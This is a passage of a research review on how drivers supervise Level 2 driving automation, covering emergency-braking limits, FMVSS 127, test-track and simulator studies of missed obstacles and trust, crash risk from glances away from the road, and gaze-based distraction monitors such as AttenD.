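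A Level 2 system may not brake for a stationary obstacle at high speed because it is designed to avoid false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but a bridge support or an overhead sign can return a signal much like that of a parked car. At high speed, the system must identify obstacles at long range, where it is more likely to pick the wrong object. Braking hard for a sign could cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

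Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a vehicle. It would brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it encountered. Making the system ignore doubtful objects prevents most of these false alarms but also causes it to miss some real vehicles.

This may be a reasonable compromise for a driver who is watching the road, but it fits badly with hands-free driving. Between 65 and 80 mph (105 and 129 km/h), the Mach-E lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while its ACC ignores stationary vehicles. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. Below that speed, the ACC can respond, but only if the sensors identify the object as a hazard with enough confidence.

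The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such cut-off for vehicles, but it requires high confidence based on combined camera and radar data. The forward collision warning can sound on radar data alone if the object is moving. If the radar detects something at night that the camera does not recognise as a threat, AEB may not brake. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in a combination of high speed, darkness and manoeuvring traffic. Drivers can also switch AEB off until they next start the car, and BlueCruise will still work.

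The Mach-E's good safety ratings are consistent with this, because the AEB tests were run well below motorway speed. When Ford built these cars, the US government's New Car Assessment Program and IIHS tested AEB against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and the European programme, Euro NCAP, tested it at up to 80 km/h. The Mach-E performed well in all three. IIHS has since raised its test speed to 43 mph (69 km/h). Euro NCAP has added cut-out tests at up to 90 km/h, but the vehicle that comes into view, 2 or 3 seconds from collision, is still moving.

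Ford is the best-documented case because the NTSB questioned its engineers. Ford says its approach to false detections is consistent with the rest of the industry, but other carmakers may set different limits, and drivers generally cannot find out what those limits are.

### The US standard for emergency braking

Almost all new US cars have AEB. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, specifies how well it must work at high speed.

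FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It covers darkness as well as daylight. Between 62 and about 90 mph (145 km/h), AEB only has to activate, and the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

Braking could save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph and braking at 1 g must start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. If a car at 74 mph (119 km/h) began braking at the same point, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph (63 km/h). In the crash data the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed lowers the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But a carmaker could meet the standard at 74 mph with a system that brakes much later and provides much less benefit.

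The deadline for complying with FMVSS 127 may change. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, obtained only small changes in November 2024, and went to court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing compliance for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its news release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that the extension is final, but it is still a proposal. It is open for public comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

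NHTSA's main argument for the delay is that the technology has progressed more slowly than the agency expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the postponement "an unnecessary delay" that puts all road users at greater risk. The test results indicate that a driver who looks away on a dark motorway cannot rely on even a recent car to stop for an obstacle.

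### Drivers reading email when the system misses an obstacle

Researchers at the University of Iowa staged such a failure in a large moving simulator. They had 24 people, aged 25 to 55, supervise Level 2 automation on a motorway for about an hour, in traffic jams at roughly 22 mph (35 km/h) and in denser but flowing traffic at roughly 55 mph (89 km/h). Participants could take their hands off the wheel. They also sorted email on a phone, and the researchers told them their pay would depend on how many messages they handled correctly.

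At the end of the drive, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a dead deer in the lane. The automation did not detect it and gave no alert. Participants knew they were supposed to monitor the road, but not that this might happen. They had just under five seconds before the car reached the deer. The three who took longest to look up hit it before they could take control.

The researchers sorted the drivers' gaze into four patterns, ranging from "engaged" with the road to "disengaged". Just before the deer appeared, no driver showed the engaged pattern. The researchers then used each driver's recent pattern to simulate when they would next look ahead, and the actual times fell within the predicted ranges. Whether drivers looked up in time thus seems to have depended partly on where they were in their cycle of glances. In Victor's terms, the deer appeared at a bad moment for three drivers and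 at a better one for others.

Three out of 24 is 12.5 per cent, but with so few drivers the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent. The conditions also encouraged distraction, because the study paid people to read email and the car had no driver monitoring system. The researchers expect that monitoring would have cut the emailing drastically. However, five seconds is a generous amount of time to react compared with the cut-out calculated above. The study is better evidence that a silent failure can catch drivers off guard even when they know they must watch the road than of how often this will happen.

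### What happens after the driver steps in

A driver is still in danger just after looking up and touching the brake. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the largest public record of this phase, a dataset called ADAS-TO with 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the automation disengaged to 10 seconds after. The cars had openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners add to their vehicles, but in about two-thirds of the clips it only recorded while the factory system drove.

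Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, so Wang and Zhou excluded those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light. In 2,031 of the remaining 6,206 takeovers, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of those 2,031, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Across takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

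This does not mean that taking over made things worse. A gap that is closing at the moment of disengagement will go on closing until the brakes have taken effect. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which time to collision changes as:

change per second = −1 + (d × b) / c²

In this formula, d is the gap, c is the closing speed, and b is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead. Time to collision rises only when b exceeds c² / d. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, avoiding a collision takes half that braking, c² / (2 × d). With a 50-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, a driver who brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared will avoid the collision, but the time to collision will fall at first. The 78.5 per cent is therefore evidence of how long braking takes to work, and does not show that drivers braked too little or too late.

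Some of the takeovers were still close calls. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, selected for signs such as a very low time to collision or violent braking, and labelled 323 of them as cases where the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40 per cent of these, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 per cent, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. This resembles the detection problem Ford described, although the recordings cannot show whether the factory system also missed the vehicle.

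The dataset also supports the link between looming and braking. Wang and Zhou fitted a model in which braking is proportional to looming at a given speed and gap. When they supplied the motion of the vehicle ahead, the model reproduced the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.3 metres. They then applied the model to the seconds before takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human driver would allow. Adding this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, so drivers must often have had other reasons to intervene.

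ADAS-TO has no gaze data because its cameras face the road. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a driver who braked hard at the last moment had been reading a message, had been watching and waiting for the car to brake, or had looked at the hazard without registering it. Like the MIT study of Autopilot, ADAS-TO also leaves out drivers who never intervened. To measure how often drivers using Level 2 automation take a long glance away while the car is rapidly approaching an obstacle, researchers would need continuous, simultaneous recordings of the road and the driver's eyes.

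## Why drivers sometimes fail to respond while looking at the road

A driver looking straight at a stopped car may still hit it, either because they wait for the automation to brake or because they don't register the car. Experiments with supervised automation have found clear cases of drivers waiting. The evidence on whether automation makes drivers notice less is more mixed, and in some tests people noticed more with the automation on.

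### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation, supervise a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The car followed a robot-controlled lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Then the lead vehicle swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The XC90 neither braked nor warned the driver. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object.

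Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time what the drivers did.

| Time before reaching the object | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 s | The object came into view over a crest |
| 8 s | The lead vehicle hid it again |
| About 7.5 s | The median driver showed surprise, for example by stretching to see |
| 3 s | The lead vehicle swerved and revealed the object |
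| 1.3 to 1.6 s | The median driver began to steer |

Three seconds, or about 60 metres, was enough for an alert driver to avoid the object. With the response time and braking assumed in the previous section, a car at 70 km/h stops in about 57 metres, and steering round the object takes less distance. Of the 55 drivers who avoided it, nearly all steered and only six braked.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel and about half never began to steer.

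Looking away may have contributed to some of these crashes. Among the 60 drivers in the last and largest experiment, 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away during the final five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. But glancing away cannot explain why drivers who then looked ahead for two full seconds did nothing.

### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver wrongly expects the car to deal with the object. In interviews afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. One driver was about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it.

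After the event, each driver also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the high-trust and low-trust drivers, excluding four with middling ratings.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
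| Began to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Number who crashed | 21 | 0 |

The low-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds sooner than the high-trust drivers, a large difference when a 2-metre swerve takes about 1.2 seconds. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so the low-trust drivers were not simply quicker to spot the object. More than half of the high-trust drivers still avoided hitting it.

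The trust ratings may be biased, because someone who has just driven into an inflatable car without reacting has a reason to say they trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association that may not be causal.

They suggest that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, and prompts action when the prediction fails. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the object's image to stop growing, and realises that something is wrong only when the image keeps growing. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), whom they cite, found a similar delay. When ACC failed without warning, drivers who had been using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. The explanation fits both results, but the test-track experiment was not designed to test it.

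Failure to notice the object probably contributed too. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it before the lead vehicle swerved, although the videos show them looking towards it when it first came into view. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn's team corrected for multiple comparisons. Drivers who did not notice the object early lost several seconds to prepare and then had to respond within three seconds.

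### What reminders and instructions changed

All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the system's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of classroom-style training, with videos, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road.

| Object | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who crashed |
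|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | Manual | Eyes | 5 of 16 |
| Bag | Training | Eyes | 4 of 15 |
| Bag | Training | Eyes and hands | 4 of 15 |
| Inflatable car | Training | Eyes | 3 of 15 |
| Inflatable car | Training | Eyes and hands | 5 of 15 |

The reminders did make drivers look at the road more. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 30 other drivers supervised the car without reminders and with only brief instructions. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, one for 39.6 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers who had both reminders and the manual looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch. Shortly before the obstacle, the 76 drivers with reminders spent 93 per cent of the time looking at the path ahead, compared with 76 per cent for the 30 without.

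Even with better gaze and fuller training, more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel made no clear difference. With the requirement, 9 of 30 drivers crashed, compared with 7 of 30 without it, and the two groups began to steer at about the same time. Because the groups were small, the results are compatible with anything from a 16-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 29-point increase. Pipkorn and colleagues note that hands on the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as a sudden wrong turn of the steering, which they did not test.

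The experiment also cannot show how many crashes the reminders and instructions prevented, because it had no comparable group without them. The 30 drivers in the earlier experiment are not comparable because their car braked by itself 2 seconds before impact. Only one of them had started steering by then, but most drivers in the later experiment had not either.

Experiencing one failure did not reliably keep drivers from crashing later. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

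A direct request to take over worked much better. In her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports no crashes in the same event when an automated driving function issued a takeover request beforehand. Drivers could evidently manage the manoeuvre once they knew they had to perform it. But a Level 2 system cannot issue such a request for an object it has missed.

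### Waiting to see what the car would do

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested whether describing a system more modestly makes drivers respond sooner. They gave 96 people in Virginia either a favourable or a cautious description of a car's steering support, and independently set the support to high or low capability. Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then at 40 mph (64 km/h) on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos.

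On the seventh of 12 track runs, each participant faced one of two surprise events without an alert. Either a hidden safety driver steered the car over the lane line, or the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal another that had slowed to 20 mph. Neither the system's description nor its real capability reliably affected how quickly the situation was resolved. In 13 cases, the participant had not reacted after six seconds and the experimenter stepped in.

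Some drivers who were looking ahead did not brake for the slow vehicle at all. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". The Volvo drivers behaved similarly, but these drivers were partly right to expect the car to respond, since the ACC could slow it for the vehicle ahead. Waiting is dangerous only when the system does not respond, but a driver may be unable to tell until late whether it will.

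The description influenced how people supervised the system. Those who had heard the favourable version had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of a sampled stretch of public road, regardless of what the system could actually do. After the surprise, participants spent less time looking away from the road, especially at the video, where the share of time fell by 8 percentage points. Their stated trust did not fall measurably. Russell and colleagues had no group driving manually, so their results cannot show how much the automation itself delayed responses.

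### Hazards seen as early but acted on later

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) compared manual and automated driving in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph (48 km/h) four times: manually and under hands-off Level 2 automation, each by day and after dark. Every drive contained six events. In three, a pedestrian stepped out from the left or right, or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. The other three began the same way, but the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the car waited.

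Lee's team measured when each driver first looked at the pedestrian or car. In five of the six events, automation made no reliable difference. In the sixth, where a pedestrian approached from the left and stopped, drivers looked sooner under automation, after 1.58 seconds instead of 2.07. They suspect this was chance, because the matching event in which the pedestrian stepped out looked identical at first, yet drivers did not look sooner under automation.

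Drivers nevertheless acted later under automation in all three events that became dangerous. The times below are relative to the moment each event became dangerous.

| Event | First braking or steering, manual | First braking or steering, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

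The delay was between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in one second. Manual drivers were also more likely to slow or steer for pedestrians who stayed on the pavement.

Darkness delayed drivers' first look at pedestrians from the left by roughly half a second, though only one of the two results met the study's threshold for statistical significance. It did not reliably change how soon drivers braked or steered when a hazard materialised, and it did not change the effect of automation.

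Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond, even though the researchers had told them that it could not detect any hazard. Drivers may also have needed time to take hold of the wheel again. The instructions may have contributed too, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible and braking switched it off. This gave Level 2 drivers a reason, which manual drivers did not have, to wait until they clearly needed to slow down for a pedestrian. The experiment shows a delay between looking and acting, but does not establish that misplaced trust caused it.

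The finding that automation left detection largely intact agrees with three earlier simulator studies that Lee and colleagues cite. In one of them, Greenlee and colleagues asked drivers to press a button when they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance was similar in the two modes, but it declined more over time under Level 2 automation. The drives in Lee and colleagues' study lasted about nine minutes, with an event roughly every minute, so inattention had little time to develop.

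### The teddy bear and the billboards

In the IIHS study *Bears in our midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021) tested what drivers notice by fixing an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket to the back of a car. The car overtook each of 31 drivers three times in about an hour on Interstate 70 in Maryland, staying in view for about 30 seconds each time. Afterwards, a researcher asked the drivers whether they had seen anything odd and, if they remembered the bear, how many times they had seen it.

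All 31 participants drove a Mercedes-Benz C300. Twenty were unfamiliar with Level 2 automation, of whom ten drove with it on and ten with it off. The other eleven used it regularly and drove with it on. Eight participants did not recall the bear, 16 recalled it but not how many times it appeared, and seven got both right. The regular users did best, and nearly all of them remembered the bear. The unfamiliar drivers with the automation on did worst, and those with it off did somewhat better.

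Mueller and colleagues suggest that automation frees attention for people who are used to it but adds work for beginners. The groups were too small for proper statistical tests, and the study had no group of regular users driving with the system off. People who choose to use Level 2 automation several days a week may be more observant in any car. The test also depended on memory, so a driver who saw the bear and forgot it would count as having missed it.

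The eye-tracking data show that more time looking ahead is not always better. In ordinary stretches of the drive, people who later failed to recall the bear spent 77 per cent of the time looking at the centre of the road, compared with 71 per cent for those who answered everything correctly. Those who answered correctly looked more to the sides and in the rear-view mirror. The pattern was less clear when the bear was in view, as the group with intermediate recall then looked at the centre most.

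*Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, replaces "situational awareness" in the title with "attending to surprise on-road events". The new wording is more modest and more accurate, because the bear was conspicuous but harmless and drivers did not have to brake for it.

In the simulator study *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) found that drivers noticed more things irrelevant to driving under Level 2 automation than when driving manually. They recruited 27 people to drive for ten minutes in each mode, passing ten billboards with company logos each time, and then gave them a surprise test on which logos they had seen.

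| Average per drive | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards looked at, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Drivers recognised about 70 per cent of the billboards they had looked at under automation, compared with 51 per cent in manual driving, so they were evidently taking in what they saw. But on the approaches to the billboards, the share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 65 to 42 per cent. Jalal Eddine and colleagues argue that this absorption could slow a takeover. They did not test takeovers, and the lane ahead was always empty, so glancing at a billboard had no consequences.

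If drivers recognised about half of the 4.2 billboards they had looked at while driving manually, roughly two of the 4.4 they recognised had no recorded fixation. Guessing explains only part of this, since participants wrongly claimed to have seen just 9 per cent of the logos that had never appeared. Drivers may have seen the rest in peripheral vision, or looked at them too briefly for the eye tracker's 150-millisecond minimum.

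### Whether test-track automation breeds too much trust

The Volvo test car made almost no mistakes before the obstacle appeared. It kept its lane precisely, the lead vehicle followed a programmed path, and there was no other traffic. On a real road, lane centering may wander or switch off, and each lapse reminds the driver that the system is fallible. Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to trust the system less and steer more when its steering is less precise.

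The setting may have encouraged passivity in other ways. Participants worked for the company that made the car, and a safety driver sat behind them. Some of those who hit the bag said that the test was controlled and a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two said they deliberately did not intervene. The result therefore does not show that 28 per cent of drivers would hit a stopped car on a motorway.

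Yet drivers also trust imperfect systems a great deal. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, so such experiences do not reliably correct overtrust. Trust also rose over the session in Russell's experiment, despite the staged failure.

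Owners have far longer to form their expectations than the 30 minutes the Volvo drivers had, which also weakens the objection. *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study at Virginia Tech and Ford, gives some idea of how fast trust can form. After about two hours on public roads, only 2 of 34 drivers intervened when their car braked or swerved for a cardboard box on a test track. However, this was simulated Level 3 automation and the car avoided the box, so not intervening was reasonable.

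The objection is a stronger reason to doubt the size of the Volvo result than its cause. As Level 2 systems make fewer everyday errors, they will become more like the test car, but they may still miss the same rare obstacles.

### What gaze alone leaves out

The chance that a driver avoids an obstacle the automation has missed can be written as a product:

P(avoid) = P(look) × P(notice, having looked) × P(act in time, having noticed)

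Gaze data can't show whether a driver who is looking at the road will respond to a hazard. In the Volvo experiment, 75 of 76 drivers (about 99 per cent) looked ahead throughout the last two seconds, but only 55 of those 75 (about 73 per cent) avoided the object. Correcting the remaining driver's gaze in those two seconds could have prevented at most one of the 21 crashes.

Looking away is still unsafe, because a driver who isn't looking at the road won't respond to a hazard unless peripheral vision or a warning alerts them. A long glance away is good evidence of danger, but gaze on the road is much weaker evidence of safety. The driver may be waiting for the car to brake or, as in the Philadelphia crash, a phone may be in the same line of sight as the road.

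Drivers' gaze over a longer period may be more informative than their gaze at the critical moment. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019) of the 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Low attention to the road, slow responses to reminders and unusually concentrated gaze were each associated with crashing, and 70 per cent of those who crashed had shown low attention. A monitor that rewarded only time spent looking at the road centre would detect low attention but would give unusually concentrated gaze a high score. It could also penalise the mirror checks and sideways looks that were more common among the drivers who noticed the bear.

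## When looking away becomes dangerous

A driver looking at a phone cannot respond to what appears on the road, but most glances away do no harm, and mirror checks make driving safer. Researchers and regulators have used four criteria to separate harmless from dangerous looking away: the length of a single glance, the total time a task takes the eyes off the road, the pattern of looking away and back, and how demanding the road is at that moment. The risk figures behind these criteria come mostly from people who steered and controlled speed themselves, so it is uncertain how far the figures apply to Level 2 automation.

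### The two-second claim

According to a widely repeated claim, looking away from the road for more than two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. The claim goes back to the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed ordinary driving in and around Washington, DC, for about a year. *Assessing the Effects of Driving Inattention on Relative Crash Risk* reports that the study recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes.

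Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, examined six seconds around each event: the five seconds before the trigger, such as the car ahead braking, and the second after it. They added up the time the driver's eyes were off the road ahead, and did the same for 5,000 six-second stretches of uneventful driving. They left out events in which the filmed driver was not at fault or was hit from behind. The comparison takes the form of an odds ratio:

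odds ratio = (A × D) / (B × C)

A is the number of events in which the driver looked away for a given total time, and B is the number in which the driver never looked away. C and D are the same two counts for uneventful driving. Suppose 100 events and 500 uneventful stretches include more than two seconds of looking away, while 200 events and 2,200 uneventful stretches include none. The odds ratio is (100 × 2,200) / (200 × 500) = 2.2. Because crashes and near-crashes are rare, the risk is roughly 2.2 times as high when the driver looks away for more than two seconds in total as when the driver never looks away.

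The table shows the study's actual odds ratios, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Total time looking away in six seconds | All glances | Without mirror checks and looks at traffic through side windows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 (0.91–1.89) | 1.13 (0.67–1.92) |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 0.82 (0.60–1.13) | 1.12 (0.79–1.59) |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 0.92 (0.65–1.31) | 1.14 (0.79–1.65) |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 1.26 (0.89–1.79) | 1.41 (0.98–2.04) |
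| Over 2.0 s | 2.19 (1.72–2.78) | 2.27 (1.79–2.86) |

These times are totals, so three 0.7-second looks at a screen add up to 2.1 seconds and belong in the last row, although none of them comes near two seconds. Klauer and colleagues correctly write "glances totaling more than 2 seconds" in their abstract, but elsewhere in the report they write of glances longer than two seconds, and others have repeated the looser wording. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (Deng, Yang and Bian, 2026), for example, attributes the doubled risk to "a single glance".

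In the study, the longest glance away around the trigger averaged about 1.5 seconds in crashes, 1 second in near-crashes and 0.7 seconds in uneventful driving. Longer glances were associated with crashes, but an average of 1.5 seconds means that many of the drivers who crashed had not looked away for two seconds at a stretch.

The figures also don't show that danger begins at two seconds. The last row of the table combines all durations from just over two seconds to the full six, and its confidence interval overlaps with that of the row above. If risk climbed steadily from about 1.5 seconds, the table would look much the same.

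"Crash risk" is also a loose description, because near-crashes outnumbered crashes by 11 to 1 in the study as a whole, and "crash" covered any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed. Some drivers were also involved far more often than others, with 27 of 105 drivers accounting for 204 of the 279 crashes and near-crashes that involved secondary tasks or drowsiness. If those drivers also followed too closely or drove too fast, those habits caused some of the risk attributed to looking away.

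Comparing drivers with themselves removes much of this bias. When Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2010) did so in *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data*, the odds ratio for two seconds or more of looking away fell to 1.6, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.0. It was 1.3 for three seconds or more within a 15-second period.

In the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014), Victor's team studied rear-end events from SHRP 2 and estimated an odds ratio of 2.1 for looking away for more than two seconds, with a wide interval of 1.2 to 3.6. Timing made a larger difference. Compared with drivers who kept their eyes ahead, those who looked away throughout the two seconds around the trigger, usually the moment the car in front braked, had 4.3 times the odds of a crash or near-crash. Those who looked away throughout the preceding two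 seconds had 2.1 times the odds.

In manual driving, looking away from the road for a total of more than two seconds within a six-second period is associated with roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times the risk of a crash or near-crash. The risk is greatest when the driver is looking away just as the traffic changes.

### Limits for testing in-car devices

The *Visual-Manual NHTSA Driver Distraction Guidelines for In-Vehicle Electronic Devices* (NHTSA, 2013) set glance limits that carmakers can test before a car goes on sale. They cover secondary tasks on a car's built-in screens and controls. Test participants carry out a task, such as entering an address, while researchers measure their glances. The average glance away from the road should last no more than 2 seconds, and the total for the task should not exceed 12 seconds. If a task fails, NHTSA recommends that the carmaker block the driver from doing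 it while driving.

The test has two main versions. In one, participants follow another vehicle in a driving simulator. In the other, they wear goggles that alternate between open and closed, switching every 1.5 seconds in NHTSA's trial of the method. The closed periods simulate a driver's repeated glances back at the road, so a task scores poorly if people lose their place whenever the goggles close.

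NHTSA based the 12-second maximum for other tasks on how long drivers take their eyes off the road to tune a radio by hand, according to the trade publication Radio World. The carmakers' guidelines had allowed 20 seconds. The limit therefore reflects what drivers and regulators had long accepted, rather than a point at which crashes become more common. Critics of NHTSA's draft objected that the agency had not shown tasks with longer totals to be less safe.

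The objection is still reasonable. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) write in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that total eyes-off-road time has not been directly linked to crash risk. Klauer and Guo's reanalysis doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the 100-Car figures total the time spent looking away over six seconds, whereas NHTSA's limit applies to the total over a task of any length. Twelve seconds of looking away is 60 per cent of a 20-second task but 4 per cent of a five-minute one.

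Monk's team, from the consulting firm Exponent and from Google, raised the point for a practical reason. They tested Google's voice assistant Gemini Live with 32 drivers on public roads. Over a conversation lasting minutes, a driver's glances away from the road will eventually total more than 12 seconds, even if each is brief and the driver looks at the road for long periods in between. Mean glance duration in the study stayed well below two seconds.

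Some tasks that fail the guidelines do increase crash risk. In a study that the U.S. Department of Transportation cited when it announced the guidelines, text messaging took drivers' eyes off the road for a total of 23.3 seconds on average and doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

A task can also meet both limits despite one very long glance. For example, six 1-second glances and one 5-second glance have a mean of 1.6 seconds and a total of 11 seconds. This weakness matters more in Level 2 driving than in manual driving because drivers' glances vary more. The guidelines also don't cover what a car should do when a particular driver has looked away for too long, because they are meant for deciding which functions a carmaker should offer.

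### AttenD

AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, works while the car is moving and keeps a running account of looks away and back. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, describe how it works:

1. The account, called a buffer, holds at most 2 seconds.
2. The buffer drains while the driver looks outside the "field relevant for driving", which is the view through the windows within a 90-degree circle, apart from the mirrors.
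3. A look at a mirror or the speedometer costs nothing for the first second.
4. When the driver looks back, the buffer stays where it is for 0.1 seconds, to allow the eyes to refocus and the mind to return to the road. Then it refills.
5. A driver with more than 1.8 seconds in the buffer counts as fully attentive. A driver whose buffer reaches zero counts as distracted.
6. The car warns a distracted driver only above 50 km/h, and only if the driver is not signalling, braking or steering sharply.

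One unbroken look at a phone empties a full buffer in two seconds, but repeated shorter looks can empty it too. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 0.8 seconds at a time, with 0.4 seconds on the road in between. The buffer drains at one second per second and refills at the same rate after a 0.1-second delay. Each look at the phone then drains 0.8 seconds and each look at the road restores only 0.3, so the buffer is down to 0.5 seconds when the fourth look at the phone begins. It runs out half a second later, 4.1 seconds after the first look began.

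A timer that restarts with each glance would never detect a driver who looks back and forth quickly enough. *Adaptive automation* reported this problem in an experiment where software switched automated driving on when the driver looked away for long enough. Some drivers looked back and forth so quickly that the software never counted enough time away to act.

Another approach is to calculate the percentage of gaze on the road centre. In 2005, Victor proposed warning the driver when this falls below 58 per cent over a minute. But a driver who normally keeps 75 per cent of gaze on the road centre and then looks at a phone for five seconds still scores about 69 per cent for that minute. Victor therefore combined the percentage with a limit on single glances, whereas AttenD uses one account for both.

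Kircher and colleagues tried AttenD with seven drivers in a Saab 9-3. For about ten days, the car recorded distraction without alerting the driver. For the next three weeks, the seat vibrated to warn distracted drivers. When drivers were fully attentive, about 70 per cent of their gaze was on the road centre. Ten seconds before the buffer ran out, this share had already fallen to about 40 per cent, so most episodes involved looking back and forth rather than one long glance. The vibration made no visible difference to how gaze recovered, though with seven drivers the researchers ran no statistical tests.

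AttenD's two-second limit is no better proven than the other limits. Kircher and colleagues found that AttenD and the road-centre percentage rose and fell together, but they stress that neither is well enough established to serve as ground truth for distraction.

### How long a driver must look back

An empty buffer refills fully after 2.1 seconds of looking at the road. That may be enough time to correct the steering, but there is reason to doubt that it is enough to understand the traffic.

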